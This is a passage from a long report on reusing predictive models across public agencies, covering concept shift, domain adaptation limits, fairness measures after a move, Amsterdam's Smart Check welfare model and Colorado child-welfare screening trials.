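| Common mix | Receiving | 79.1% | −10.0 (concept shift) |
| Receiving mix | Receiving | 70.0% | −9.1 (mix) |

Concept shift accounts for 10 of the 22.5 points lost, or 44 percent. In WhyShift the share was usually higher. Among 169 pairs of source and target where accuracy fell by more than 8 points, concept shift explained over half of the loss in 87 percent of cases. (The paper's introduction gives 80 percent.) Its census examples include these:

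| Move | Prediction | Accuracy lost | Share due to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| California to Puerto Rico | Income above $50,000 | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Mississippi to Hawaii | Residential mobility | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Nebraska to Louisiana | Public health insurance | 16.5 points | 62% |
| 2010 to 2017 | Public health insurance | 6.4 points | 13% |

The last row suggests that testing a model later in the same place may reveal little about how it will perform in a different one. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features are the main reason for concept shift. They found that predicted incomes differed most between California and Puerto Rico for college graduates in business and education. The census records their degree and occupation but not the local economy, which determines how much these pay. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) develops this kind of analysis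 into statistical tests of whether a model performs much worse for any subgroup and which type of shift explains the decline. Both methods require outcomes from the new place.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, seem to contradict WhyShift. They tested 19 methods on 15 tasks. Models predicting which households received food stamps lost 2.4 points of accuracy in a new region, and models predicting public health insurance coverage lost 14.5 points on people with a different disability status. Accuracy tended to fall more where the base rate had changed more (a correlation of about 0.7), but the loss had no clear relation to concept shift.

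The two results conflict less than they seem to. Gardner and colleagues use "label shift" for any change in the base rate, which they note is broader than the usual meaning. A base rate can change because the mix of cases differs, because the same cases carry different risks, or both, so their finding doesn't rule out concept shift as the underlying cause. Accuracy also depends directly on the base rate, even when a model's error rates stay the same. A model that detects 80 percent of incorrect claims and wrongly flags 10 percent of correct ones is 88 percent accurate if 20 percent of claims are incorrect, and 82 percent accurate if 80 percent are.

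TableShift and WhyShift also disagree about whether the model that performs best in the source setting is a good choice elsewhere. In TableShift, accuracy before and after a move had a correlation of 0.81. In WhyShift's move from California to Puerto Rico, accuracy in California explained only 19 percent of the variation in accuracy in Puerto Rico. TableShift's figure pools 15 tasks, some of which are easier than others in every setting, and this alone produces a correlation. WhyShift's comparison is closer to the situation of an agency choosing between several models for one task.

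Neither benchmark measures how likely a given move is to fail. Gardner and colleagues kept only datasets on which accuracy had changed significantly, and the 87 percent in WhyShift applies only to moves with a large loss. None of the tasks is about incorrect claims.

Later work supports the WhyShift result but has not filled that gap. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; revised August 2025) expanded the testbed to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Concept shift was again the most common type, and methods designed to be robust did no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) uses 7,650 moves between places in census data and tries to make up for missing variables by adding written context. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) extends TableShift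 to nine models pre-trained on many tables, but covers only home loans, lead in children's blood and voting.

Medical studies point to a mixture of causes. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) compares ordinary tests at other hospitals with tests limited to patients who resemble the original ones. At one hospital, a marked gap in performance remained even among similar patients, which suggests the model itself was less reliable there. *When Validation Fails* (Azam, 2025) describes attempts to repair a blood pressure model that had failed on data from other hospitals. The model explained about 25 percent of the variation in systolic pressure in internal tests, but in external tests, using only the 16 inputs available everywhere, it did worse than predicting the average for every patient. It still did worse after reweighting for covariate shift, and the best recalibration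 explained only 2 percent of the variation. Concept shift would produce this pattern, but the results don't prove it was the cause.

### Three employers, one questionnaire

*Learning about Markets from Models* (Alidaee, Khanna and Koning, November 2026) comes closer to isolating differences in circumstances, because the inputs and the outcome were the same at every company. It uses data from a hiring platform in Mexico. Workers at a consumer goods company, a coffeehouse chain and a clothing retailer all answered the same 42 questions about traits such as diligence and emotional control. The outcome was whether they were still employed there after 90 days.

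The researchers trained a separate model for each of the three firms, using 8,119 workers in total. Each model did well at its own firm, with AUCs of 0.855, 0.891 and 0.914. They then used all three to score the same 172,242 applications. The rank correlations between the models' scores were −0.07, −0.08 and −0.11, so an applicant's score from one model barely predicted their score from another. If the firms had differed only in how many workers stay, the models should have ranked the applicants in roughly the same order. In the middle of the range for emotional control, having more of it raised the predicted chance of staying at two firms and lowered it at the third.

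Part of the disagreement is noise. When the researchers split each firm's data in half and trained a model on each half, the two models' rankings had a correlation of only 0.38 to 0.45. Models from different firms agreed far less. Neither label shift nor covariate shift can explain the remaining disagreement, because both would leave the order of the applicants unchanged.

But the comparison is between models, and nobody observed the same worker at two firms. The outcomes are also selective labels, because each firm had hired its workers by its own procedure before the platform began screening. If one firm's managers accept people with little emotional control only when they have other strengths, the trait will look less important there than it really is. The workers also differed in age, averaging 33 at the consumer goods company and about 25 at the other two. Two public offices that apply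 the same law would probably differ less than these firms did. Even so, three excellent local AUCs did not mean that the firms could exchange models, and an agency should not infer from success in several places that one frozen model would work in all of them.

### Why unlabelled local data can't settle the question

Before it investigates anyone, a receiving agency has the features of its claims but not their outcomes, and no analysis of these features can rule out concept shift. Two agencies could have identical files, with every claim in one having the outcome that the source agency's experience would suggest and every outcome in the other reversed. Any method that uses only source data and local features must give the same answers for both. Each answer that is right for one agency is wrong for the other, so the two error rates add up to 100 percent and at least one is 50 percent or more.

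A complete reversal is unrealistic, and one might hope that a few reasonable assumptions would exclude such cases. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three:

- the features have a similar distribution in both places;
- a single simple rule would be accurate in both;
- covariate shift holds.

"Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation" considers three assumptions: the same features predict the same outcome in both agencies (covariate shift), the features are distributed similarly in both, and at least one of the candidate models would be accurate in both. The paper proves that under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed without outcomes from the new agency. Only the similarity of features can be checked in advance, since the other assumptions concern outcomes.

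One of their examples shows that covariate shift can hold without making a model transferable. In a version adapted to claims, the source agency records only incomes that are an odd number of euros, and the receiving agency records only even ones. Every claim in the source agency is correct, and every claim in the receiving agency is incorrect. The incomes are spread over the same range, so any wide income band contains nearly the same share of claims in both agencies. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no exact income occurs in both agencies and so none can have two different risks. Yet a rule learned in the source agency gets almost every claim in the receiving agency wrong. The example is artificial, but few real claims match exactly across dozens of features, so an analyst always has to assume that similar claims have similar risks.

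Reweighting the source cases does not remove the difficulty. Ben-David and colleagues constructed pairs of problems that look identical in the available data, yet reweighting greatly improves the result in one and makes it much worse in the other. These are worst-case theorems and don't imply that most transfers fail. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, by Ben-David and Urner, also describes settings in which unlabelled local data provably helps. Such data can make a transfer more accurate if the assumptions are right, but it can't show that they are right.

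The same limit applies to software that monitors a model without outcome data. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alarm for pre-trained tabular models. The alarm briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch of cases while staying accurate on a set with known outcomes. If this is unusually easy, the new cases probably differ from the old ones. The alarm did well on 14 datasets, but its guarantee against false alarms treats a batch as normal whenever the features have the same distribution as before. With a 5 percent test level and 99 calibration rounds, the guarantee limits alarms to 6 percent of such batches. These include batches where only the outcomes have changed, so the alarm will miss that change at least 94 percent of the time.

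### What sensitivity analysis offers instead

An agency that can't rule out concept shift can still ask how much of it the model would tolerate. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, start from covariate shift and then relax that assumption by a chosen amount. For a yes-or-no outcome, their model can be written as

odds in receiving agency = e^η × odds in source agency, for claims with the same features.

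If η is 0, covariate shift holds. A positive η means every claim is riskier than the source data suggest, and a negative η means every claim is less risky. The analyst can't determine η from the data, so they calculate the model's performance for a range of η values.

Suppose the receiving agency has 10,000 claims and the model flags 1,000. According to the source agency's experience, 50 percent of the flagged claims and 5 percent of the others should be incorrect. Halving or doubling the odds gives the following results:

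| Odds multiplied by | Base rate | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.6% | 33% | 59% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 15.2% | 67% | 44% |

If the agency considers the model worth using only when at least 40 percent of flags are right, it can ask whether its base rate could be below about 7 percent. At that rate, the odds are two-thirds of those in the source agency and precision is 40 percent. This question is more manageable than estimating η, because staff may have some idea of the base rate from past audits, while nobody has an intuition about η.

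Steingrimsson and colleagues choose their range in the same way. Their model predicts death within ten years among heart patients who had surgery. The source data came from patients who had declined to join a randomised trial, and the target population was the patients in the trial. The death rate in the source was 18.6 percent, so they considered rates from half to double that figure, which meant values of η from −0.95 to 1.25. They measured performance by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. It ranged from 0.11 to 0.27. Predicting 50 percent for every patient would score 0.25, so the model was useful at one end of the range and worse than that constant prediction at the other. Someone who knew only that the death rate lay in this range could not have relied on the model.

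A narrow range of results is reassuring only if the real difference has the assumed form. A single factor for all claims can't represent the irregular incomes in the first example, where risk fell for one group and stayed the same for the other. It also can't represent the Mexican employers, because the same trait had opposite effects in different employers' models. The agency can use separate factors for different types of claim, but it then has to judge which types might differ and by how much. Its caseworkers may know that the receiving agency treats irregular incomes differently, but they are less likely to know about a difference that neither agency records.

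## Equal treatment of groups after a move

A model that performs well overall in a receiving agency may still treat one group of claimants worse than another. The source agency may have checked for this and found no difference between, say, men and women. Whether that result still holds after the move depends largely on how the source agency measured equality, because some measures change whenever the groups' base rates do.

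### Four measures from one confusion matrix

An agency can draw up a confusion matrix for each group and compare any of four figures. Here π, d and f are the group's own base rate, detection rate and false positive rate:

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Share of the group's claims that the model flags | πd + (1 − π)f | None |
| False positive rate | Share of the group's correct claims that it flags | f | Flagged and unflagged claims |
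| Precision | Share of the group's flagged claims that are incorrect | πd / (πd + (1 − π)f) | Flagged claims |
| Wrongly flagged share | Correct claims that it flags, as a share of all the group's claims | (1 − π)f | Flagged claims |

Suppose a model detects 80 percent of incorrect claims and flags 20 percent of correct ones in both of two groups. In the source agency, both groups have a base rate of 10 percent, so they are equal on all four measures. In the receiving agency, one group still has a base rate of 10 percent but the other's is 40 percent:

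| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 26% | 44% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 31% | 73% |
| Wrongly flagged share | 18% | 12% |

In the example, only the false positive rates are still equal after the move. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove the general result in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, assuming label shift within each group. Under that assumption, each group keeps its own detection rate and false positive rate, so rates that were equal across groups before the move stay equal, however much the base rates change. Flag rates stay equal only if the model is no better than chance or the two groups' base rates happen to change in an exact proportion, which in the example means by the same number of percentage points.

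The proof does not show whether real agencies differ in this way. Asiaee and Aryan tested it on data they constructed so that the assumption held. In one simulation, the gap between the groups' error rates stayed at about 3 points, while the gap in flag rates grew from almost nothing to more than 20 points.

The wrongly flagged share can also make equal treatment look unequal. In the table, anyone with a correct claim faces the same 20 percent risk of a flag, but the group with more incorrect claims seems better treated because its share is 12 percent, against 18 percent for the other group. To equalise the shares at 18 percent, the agency would have to raise the false positive rate to 30 percent for the group with the lower share. The measure is better suited to describing the burden of needless investigations on a whole community.

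An agency can restore equal flag rates across groups by estimating each group's new base rate, correcting the scores as for ordinary label shift, and setting a separate threshold for each group. On US census data, this reduced the gap in flag rates from 18.9 to 1.3 points but lowered accuracy from 84.6 to 82.1 percent. In a simulation, equalising the flag rates also widened the gap in error rates from 3 to about 15 points. The method requires the agency to know each claimant's group and to hold the groups to different thresholds.

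The false positive rate is therefore the measure most likely to stay equal across groups after a move, but it is also the hardest to check, because the agency has to investigate a sample of unflagged claims. The share of flagged claims that were wrongly flagged is easier to monitor because it needs no such sample, but a move is more likely to make it unequal across groups.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

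Amsterdam chose the wrongly flagged share for Smart Check, a model the city began designing in 2019 to screen social assistance applications. Caseworkers normally do this screening and pass suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors in their applications.

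Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model, which used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. They chose a type of model that lets staff see how each feature contributes to a score.

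The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so the training data had labels only for cases the city had investigated (the selective labels problem), and cases labelled "investigation-worthy" were heavily overrepresented. The city also admitted that this label was open to interpretation.

It chose to equalise the wrongly flagged share because of the harm that a needless investigation does. It considered precision too, but thought that this measure focused too narrowly on efficiency. The choice mattered, as the first version's results by nationality show:

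| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 60.4% |
| Wrongly flagged share | 17.7% | 13.7% |

Three of the measures suggest the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants. Precision suggests the opposite, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

For its first test, the city scored applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers,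 which agencies rarely do. Unlike the model, they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

The developers then reweighted the training data and retrained the model. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others, and among the remaining cases they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between errors and features common among non-Western applicants. In a new test, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, it was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

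As a side effect, the correction widened the difference in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants and the difference in false positive rate between full-time parents and other applicants. The developers had not tried to correct the difference between men and women, which remained. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still discriminate against migrant women. In March 2022, the Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients, had already called for an end to the project, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

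The city went ahead with a live pilot from June to August 2023, in which the model screened nearly 1,600 applications. This time it was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also led to more investigations than the caseworkers' screening had, and was hardly better at finding applications that warranted investigation. In November 2023, the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot.

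### What Amsterdam's result means for a move between agencies

Smart Check stayed within one city agency, where it went from old files to live applications for the same benefit. A model reused at another agency must also handle different claimants, and often different rules and records. If a test on the city's own old files could not guarantee equal treatment there, a test on another agency's files is even less reliable.

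The case offers less evidence about why equality fails. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to the threshold, which was too low for a population with far fewer investigation-worthy cases than the training data. A higher threshold could have fixed the excess, but the reversal between groups is harder to explain.

A change in base rates alone probably did not cause it. The first version's figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch and 47 percent of the Dutch applicants in the data were worth investigating. Suppose the reweighted model wrongly flagged 15 percent of all applicants in each group, and both base rates then fell to 10 percent while the false positive rates stayed the same. The model would then wrongly flag about 34 percent of non-Dutch and 25 percent of Dutch applicants, the opposite of what happened. Unless the base rate fell much further among Dutch applicants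 than among the others, either the model's error rates changed or staff judged applications differently.

Some of the differences may also be due to chance, particularly the one between men and women. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of all applicants, a 22 percent difference would mean 132 women and 108 men. The 95 percent confidence interval for that gap runs from about −0.5 to 6.5 percentage points, so the model might have treated men and women equally. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing, which could have settled the question. But testing on live applications would have exposed more people to a model that might be discriminating against them.

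An agency that looked up Smart Check today could easily get the wrong impression of how equally the model treats groups. The city's entry in the Dutch government's register, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as "out of use" but still states that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry omits the pilot's results. A receiving agency should therefore ask for the most recent live results, broken down by group.

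Privacy law need not prevent this. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that Amsterdam could not share individual records with journalists, so the journalists sent the city their tests, and officials ran them and returned the totals. A receiving agency could propose the same arrangement to a source agency. The arrangement requires trust, however, and Amsterdam could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

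### Equality across states and hospitals

Before Amsterdam's pilot, researchers had already seen equal treatment of groups fail to carry over from one place to another. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. They trained a model in one state, tested it in the other 49, and compared the shares of White and Black people it predicted to earn more than that amount. Accuracy and the gap between the groups both varied unpredictably. When they adjusted the thresholds to make the shares equal in the first state, the gap often reappeared in others.

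Time mattered much less. A model trained on nationwide data from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, but the gap between the groups hardly changed. Amsterdam saw a reversal within about two years, but it had only 1,600 applications and a label that depended on staff judgement. Census data come from the same questions, put to a very large sample every year. An agency should not assume that its own data are as stable as a census.

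Adjusting the thresholds separately in each state and making a single nationwide adjustment both reduced the nationwide gap from about 17 points to less than 1, but accuracy was higher with separate adjustments (80.2 percent, compared with 79.2 percent). A small nationwide gap can also hide large gaps in opposite directions in individual states, so a vendor's average over many customers doesn't show whether the gap is small for any one of them.

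Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, found similar failures in medicine. They trained a model to recognise skin conditions on 12,024 cases from the United States. Its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 points on US cases, but by 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

Their second example is closer to Amsterdam's because it took place within one hospital system and involved an attempted correction. A model trained on patients in general intensive care units predicted who would stay longer than three days. Its accuracy differed between age groups by about 7 points. The researchers adjusted its predictions to equalise error rates across ages, which reduced the gap to 0.8 points in the general units, but the adjusted model had a gap of 11.4 points in the cardiac units.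 The correction fitted to the general units had made things worse in the cardiac units, even though it used error rates, the measure that survives a change in base rates.

To find out why, Schrouff and colleagues drew a causal diagram and tested which of its variables differed directly between the two settings. In the skin example, the patients' ages, the frequency of some conditions and the images differed. In the hospital example, age, sex, other illnesses and treatments differed. Error rates carry over only if patients with the same group and outcome have the same distribution of features in both places, and here they did not. The tests require some outcome data from the new setting, and with a small sample they may miss a real difference.

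Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, train models to behave consistently when the relative sizes of groups change. If a model flags 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of another, its overall flag rate can fall anywhere between those figures, depending on the groups' sizes. If it flags both groups at the same rate, the overall rate doesn't depend on their sizes. In tests on standard benchmark datasets, the method was competitive with existing ones on fairness. But its guarantee for flag rates assumes that the mix of features and outcomes within each group stays the same, which was not true of the hospital patients.

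None of these studies follows a benefits model from one agency to another. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment service based on five years of real decisions, notes that there is still little evidence of how public-sector systems behave in use.

### Can an agency borrow a fairness threshold?

An agency that measures equality on its own claims must still decide how large a difference between groups is too large. It might be tempted to copy a limit that another agency or a regulator has used. This limit applies to the result of an audit and is separate from the score above which a model flags a claim.

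*A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to test what happens when auditors borrow a fairness threshold. The audit compares people who are similar in relevant respects but live in different areas. It counts the pairs in which the person from the area with more members of a protected group gets the worse outcome, and gives more weight to pairs whose areas differ more. Even a fair system produces some of these pairs by chance, so its disparity score is above zero by an amount that depends on who lives in each area.

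The researchers simulated cities of 800 residents and made the decisions fair in some and unfair in others. They set a threshold that only 5 percent of fair cities would exceed if outcomes did not cluster geographically. They then applied it to cities where outcomes did cluster, for reasons unrelated to the protected group, such as a local labour market. For comparison, they also calibrated the audit separately for each city. To do this, they fitted a model of a fair system to the city's data, generated 499 sets of outcomes from it, and checked whether the real score was unusually high:

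| What the auditor knows | Threshold | Fair cities flagged | Unfair cities flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| True geography and merit | Borrowed | 21.0% | 68.4% |
| True geography and merit | Local | 6.2% | 43.8% |
| Estimates from records | Borrowed | 9.2% | 27.4% |
| Estimates from records | Local | 3.4% | 22.4% |

Calibrating the threshold locally brought false alarms close to the intended 5 percent. This missed more unfair cities than the borrowed threshold did, but some of the borrowed threshold's extra detections came from flagging more cities of every kind. A real auditor would have to work with estimates and would catch only about one unfair city in five, so passing such an audit is weak evidence that a system is fair.

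No single threshold would have worked for all the simulated cities, as two of them show. The borrowed threshold was 0.0441. One fair city scored 0.0468 and failed, although it would have passed under its own threshold of 0.0508. One unfair city scored 0.0405 and passed, although it would have failed under its own threshold of 0.0396. Even with a larger sample of 1,600 residents and the true geography known, the borrowed threshold flagged 17.8 percent of fair cities.

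Jafta and colleagues conclude that regulators can standardise the procedure of an audit but not its numerical threshold. Their conclusion about the threshold is convincing for the measure they use, and simpler measures have a similar problem. Suppose a regulator allows a difference of 3 percentage points in false positive rates, and an agency checks 500 correct claims from each of two groups. The agency will find a larger difference by chance about 24 percent of the time if the true rate is 20 percent in both groups, but only 3 percent of the time if the true rate is 5 percent in both.

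The audit's result can depend on choices made before anyone looks at the outcomes. Someone must declare which people are comparable and how much geographical variation is legitimate. With the true geography known, the audit caught 46.6 percent of unfair cities when the declared pattern of legitimate variation was fairly coarse, but only 14.6 percent when it was finer. Two agencies could therefore follow the same steps on the same data and reach opposite conclusions. Jafta and colleagues acknowledge this and want auditors to record the choice in advance and also report the results under neighbouring choices.

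A regulator can still set one limit for every agency if it treats the limit as a policy on how much inequality is acceptable. Each agency would then have to show that its true difference is probably below 3 percentage points, using a sample large enough for its own error rates. With a false positive rate of 20 percent in both groups, 500 correct claims from each group would not be enough, because the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points.

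## The procedure around the score: staff, capacity and local inputs

A model can keep its error rates and treat groups equally when it moves to another agency, yet barely improve that agency's decisions. The guarantee of beneficial effect, that an agency makes better decisions with the score than without it, depends on the procedure as well as the model: who sees the score and when, what a flag triggers, how many cases staff can check, and how a person can object.

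Suppose four offices each receive the 10,000 claims from the running example, of which 2,000 are incorrect. All four use the same model, which flags 1,600 of the incorrect claims and 800 of the correct ones. A full investigation always finds an error if there is one.

| Office | Investigations a year | Choice without the score | Choice with the score | Errors found without | Errors found with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
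| A | 2,400 | Random | All flagged claims | 480 | 1,600 |
| B | 600 | Random | Flagged claims only | 120 | 400 |
| C | 600 | Random | Half the teams use flags, half choose at random | 120 | 260 |
| D | 600 | Experienced staff, right two times in three | Flagged claims only | 400 | 400 |

The score adds 1,120 errors found in office A, 280 in B, 140 in C and none in D, although its predictions are identical in all four. A trial in office A would therefore be of little use for predicting the result in D. In terms of the transport formula, the offices differ in something that lies between the flag and the result, like the helpline in the audit letter example. The source agency can supply the effect of a check, but only the receiving agency can supply the share of flagged claims that its staff will check, and what they would have checked anyway. That share can't be found in old files, because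 staff had no flags to respond to, or from a shadow run, in which the model scores live claims but nobody acts on the scores.

### From Allegheny County to Douglas County

In one case from child protection, a second agency reused mainly the method, and researchers studied the procedure as well as the model. Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Staff make more than 80 of these decisions a day, according to Allegheny County (2024). In early 2017, Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, asked the tool's developers, the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand, to explore a similar tool.

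In *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019) describe training a new model on Colorado records, choosing from 460 inputs such as earlier reports, placements in care and use of public benefits. They mention no attempt to run Allegheny's weights on Colorado cases, and those weights could hardly have run unchanged, because Allegheny has integrated health and human services data that Douglas lacked. The case therefore can't show how a frozen model would have performed.

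Frozen weights are common in this field, however. Many agencies use Structured Decision Making, a checklist that adds and subtracts points for facts about a family. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, write that states and counties share the same points, typically without validating them locally. (Vaithianathan led the development of the Douglas tool, which competes with such checklists.)

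Sources disagree on whether the new model was trained on local data. The 2019 report lists Douglas among the eleven counties that supplied the 221,519 records, but Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, write that the training data excluded it. Either way, the developers published their accuracy and calibration checks for the Denver area as a whole. Douglas has fewer removals and fewer Black and Hispanic children than the rest of that area, so good regional results could hide poor local ones. The developers also used regional data to set the cut-offs for the score, which runs from 1 to 20. A score of 20 means the riskiest 5 percent of the region, and Douglas families mostly score lower.

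The model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years if they investigate. Agencies record removals reliably, but a removal is an official decision and only a stand-in for harm. A model could predict removals well by learning which families officials treated more severely in the past.

Vaithianathan and colleagues therefore checked the score against critical incidents, meaning severe, near-fatal or fatal cases. They counted only incidents more than 60 days after a scored report, so that the report and the incident would not be part of the same episode, and found 432 children. About 27 percent of these children had earlier scored 19 or 20, the top tenth. Much of that could be chance, because the researchers used the highest score from all of a child's earlier reports. The 432 children had 957 reports, or about 2.2 each, so up to 21 percent could have reached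 the top tenth by luck.

Children who scored 17 or more were later 3.9 times as likely as other children to have a fatal or near-fatal case. The ratio was 5.6 for Hispanic children but only 1.4 for Black children, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 3.9. Black and other children with the same score had similar removal rates, so the model passed its calibration test for race. It may still have predicted the danger to Black children poorly. There were too few cases to establish a difference between groups, but the developers advised telling staff about the possible difference.

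### When to show the score, and how to notice wrong inputs

In Douglas, teams of caseworkers and supervisors meet each morning to decide which of the previous day's reports to investigate. Three months before the launch, staff reviewed recent cases again with the new scores. They agreed that the scores prompted them to look beyond the latest allegation, but the county still had to decide when a team should see the scores. Seeing the score first might save time, but it might also lead a team to investigate every high-scoring family without further thought.

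Over four weeks, the county first showed teams the score before their discussion, and later only after they had made a preliminary decision. It chose the second order. Vaithianathan and colleagues give no figures comparing decisions under the two orders, and four weeks in one county would have been too short to compare what happened to the children. A high score did not oblige a team to investigate, though managers planned to review high-scoring cases that a team wanted to close. Investigators did not see the score, because the county feared it might interfere with their judgement.

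The score also depended on local computer systems. The state's database matched people with their records overnight, so no score was available for an emergency. The match also required the name, birth date and Social Security number to agree exactly. If a caller didn't know a birth date, the model could miss a family's history and give a child too low a score. The developers tested the matching on 8,117 people and found it worked very well, but they recommended extra rules, which the county adopted.

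Allegheny had a related problem after its own launch, when a technical fault caused errors in some calculated inputs and staff sometimes saw wrong scores. A test on historical files could not have found the fault because it arose only in live calculation.

To catch such problems in Douglas, the developers track a 100-day average of every input, with an alert if it stays more than three standard deviations from its original level for 30 days. They also check for abrupt changes every month and calculate the AUC from recent removals every quarter. They acknowledge that if half the people in the data are male and someone accidentally swaps the codes for men and women, the average won't move, but the predictions may become much worse.

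### Two trials in Colorado

Douglas County also arranged an independent randomised trial, led by researchers at Cornell University. Each morning, an administrator randomly selected which teams would see scores. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that teams with scores had slightly shorter discussions and investigated at a somewhat different rate. The trial could not establish whether children were better off, partly because of the pandemic and partly because a family reported first to a team with scores could later be reported to a team without them, or the reverse.

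Recordings from the trial suggest why the score had so little effect. Eiermann and colleagues transcribed 41 meetings covering 207 reports, and teams had access to the score for only some of those reports. They found two cases in which a high score changed a decision. Teams welcomed scores that matched their own judgment and ignored those in the middle of the range, which one caseworker called "useless". When a score surprised them, they usually explained it away.

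Some of these explanations were sound. The model doesn't use the content of the current allegation, so a child with a fresh injury and no history can get a low score. Others were based on misunderstandings, such as the belief that parents' criminal records raised the score, though the model had no access to those records. The recordings were made soon after the launch, and staff may have learned more since.

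Grimon and Mills ran a second trial in another Colorado county. They don't name it, but it was probably Larimer. Allegheny County lists Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas as the Colorado counties with similar tools, and the trial county is partly rural and 92 percent white, which fits Larimer much better than the more diverse Arapahoe.

The developers trained this model on about 500,000 records from across the state. Its AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.72 for Allegheny's. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned the families of 4,681 children to two groups, one with a score available and one without. Families who were reported again stayed in the same group. Teams saw the score after hearing the allegation but before deliberating, the order Douglas had rejected.

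Children whose families had a score available went on to have 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injury, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur about 7 percent of the time. An earlier draft by Grimon and Mills, which used only children from the first year, reported a 29 percent reduction. The main outcome, an index of six kinds of hospital visit, improved by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

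The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2020) shows that the researchers planned from the start to study hospital visits, including those for injuries. They specified these outcomes in more detail after the trial ended but before they received the records, but they had not specified the combined index. All six components moved in the right direction, which is encouraging, but the evidence for a benefit is not yet strong. The trial was also too small to show whether removals changed.

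How the benefit seems to have arisen matters more for a transfer than its exact size. Teams investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without the score, and did not investigate high-scoring children more often. They appear to have chosen better among children with similar scores. Among children who were not investigated, those whose teams had the score went on to have fewer worrying hospital visits than those in the control group. Meeting notes mention family structure and changes over time more often when a score was available. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a family's history, so the team could focus more on the new allegation.

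If they are right, the benefit depended on a group of experienced people who had time to talk and knew things the model didn't. An agency where one official decides alone, using the same records as the model, could install the same model and see no benefit.

A rule requiring investigations above a certain score would also have different effects in different offices. Grimon and Mills note that Pittsburgh has had such a rule. In their trial, when teams worked without scores, the children who scored 20 but whom teams did not investigate had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams had the scores, the index for such children was only about 0.1 standard deviations above average. A mandatory rule could have helped many of the children in the first group, but would have made little difference in the second.

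### Results from other counties

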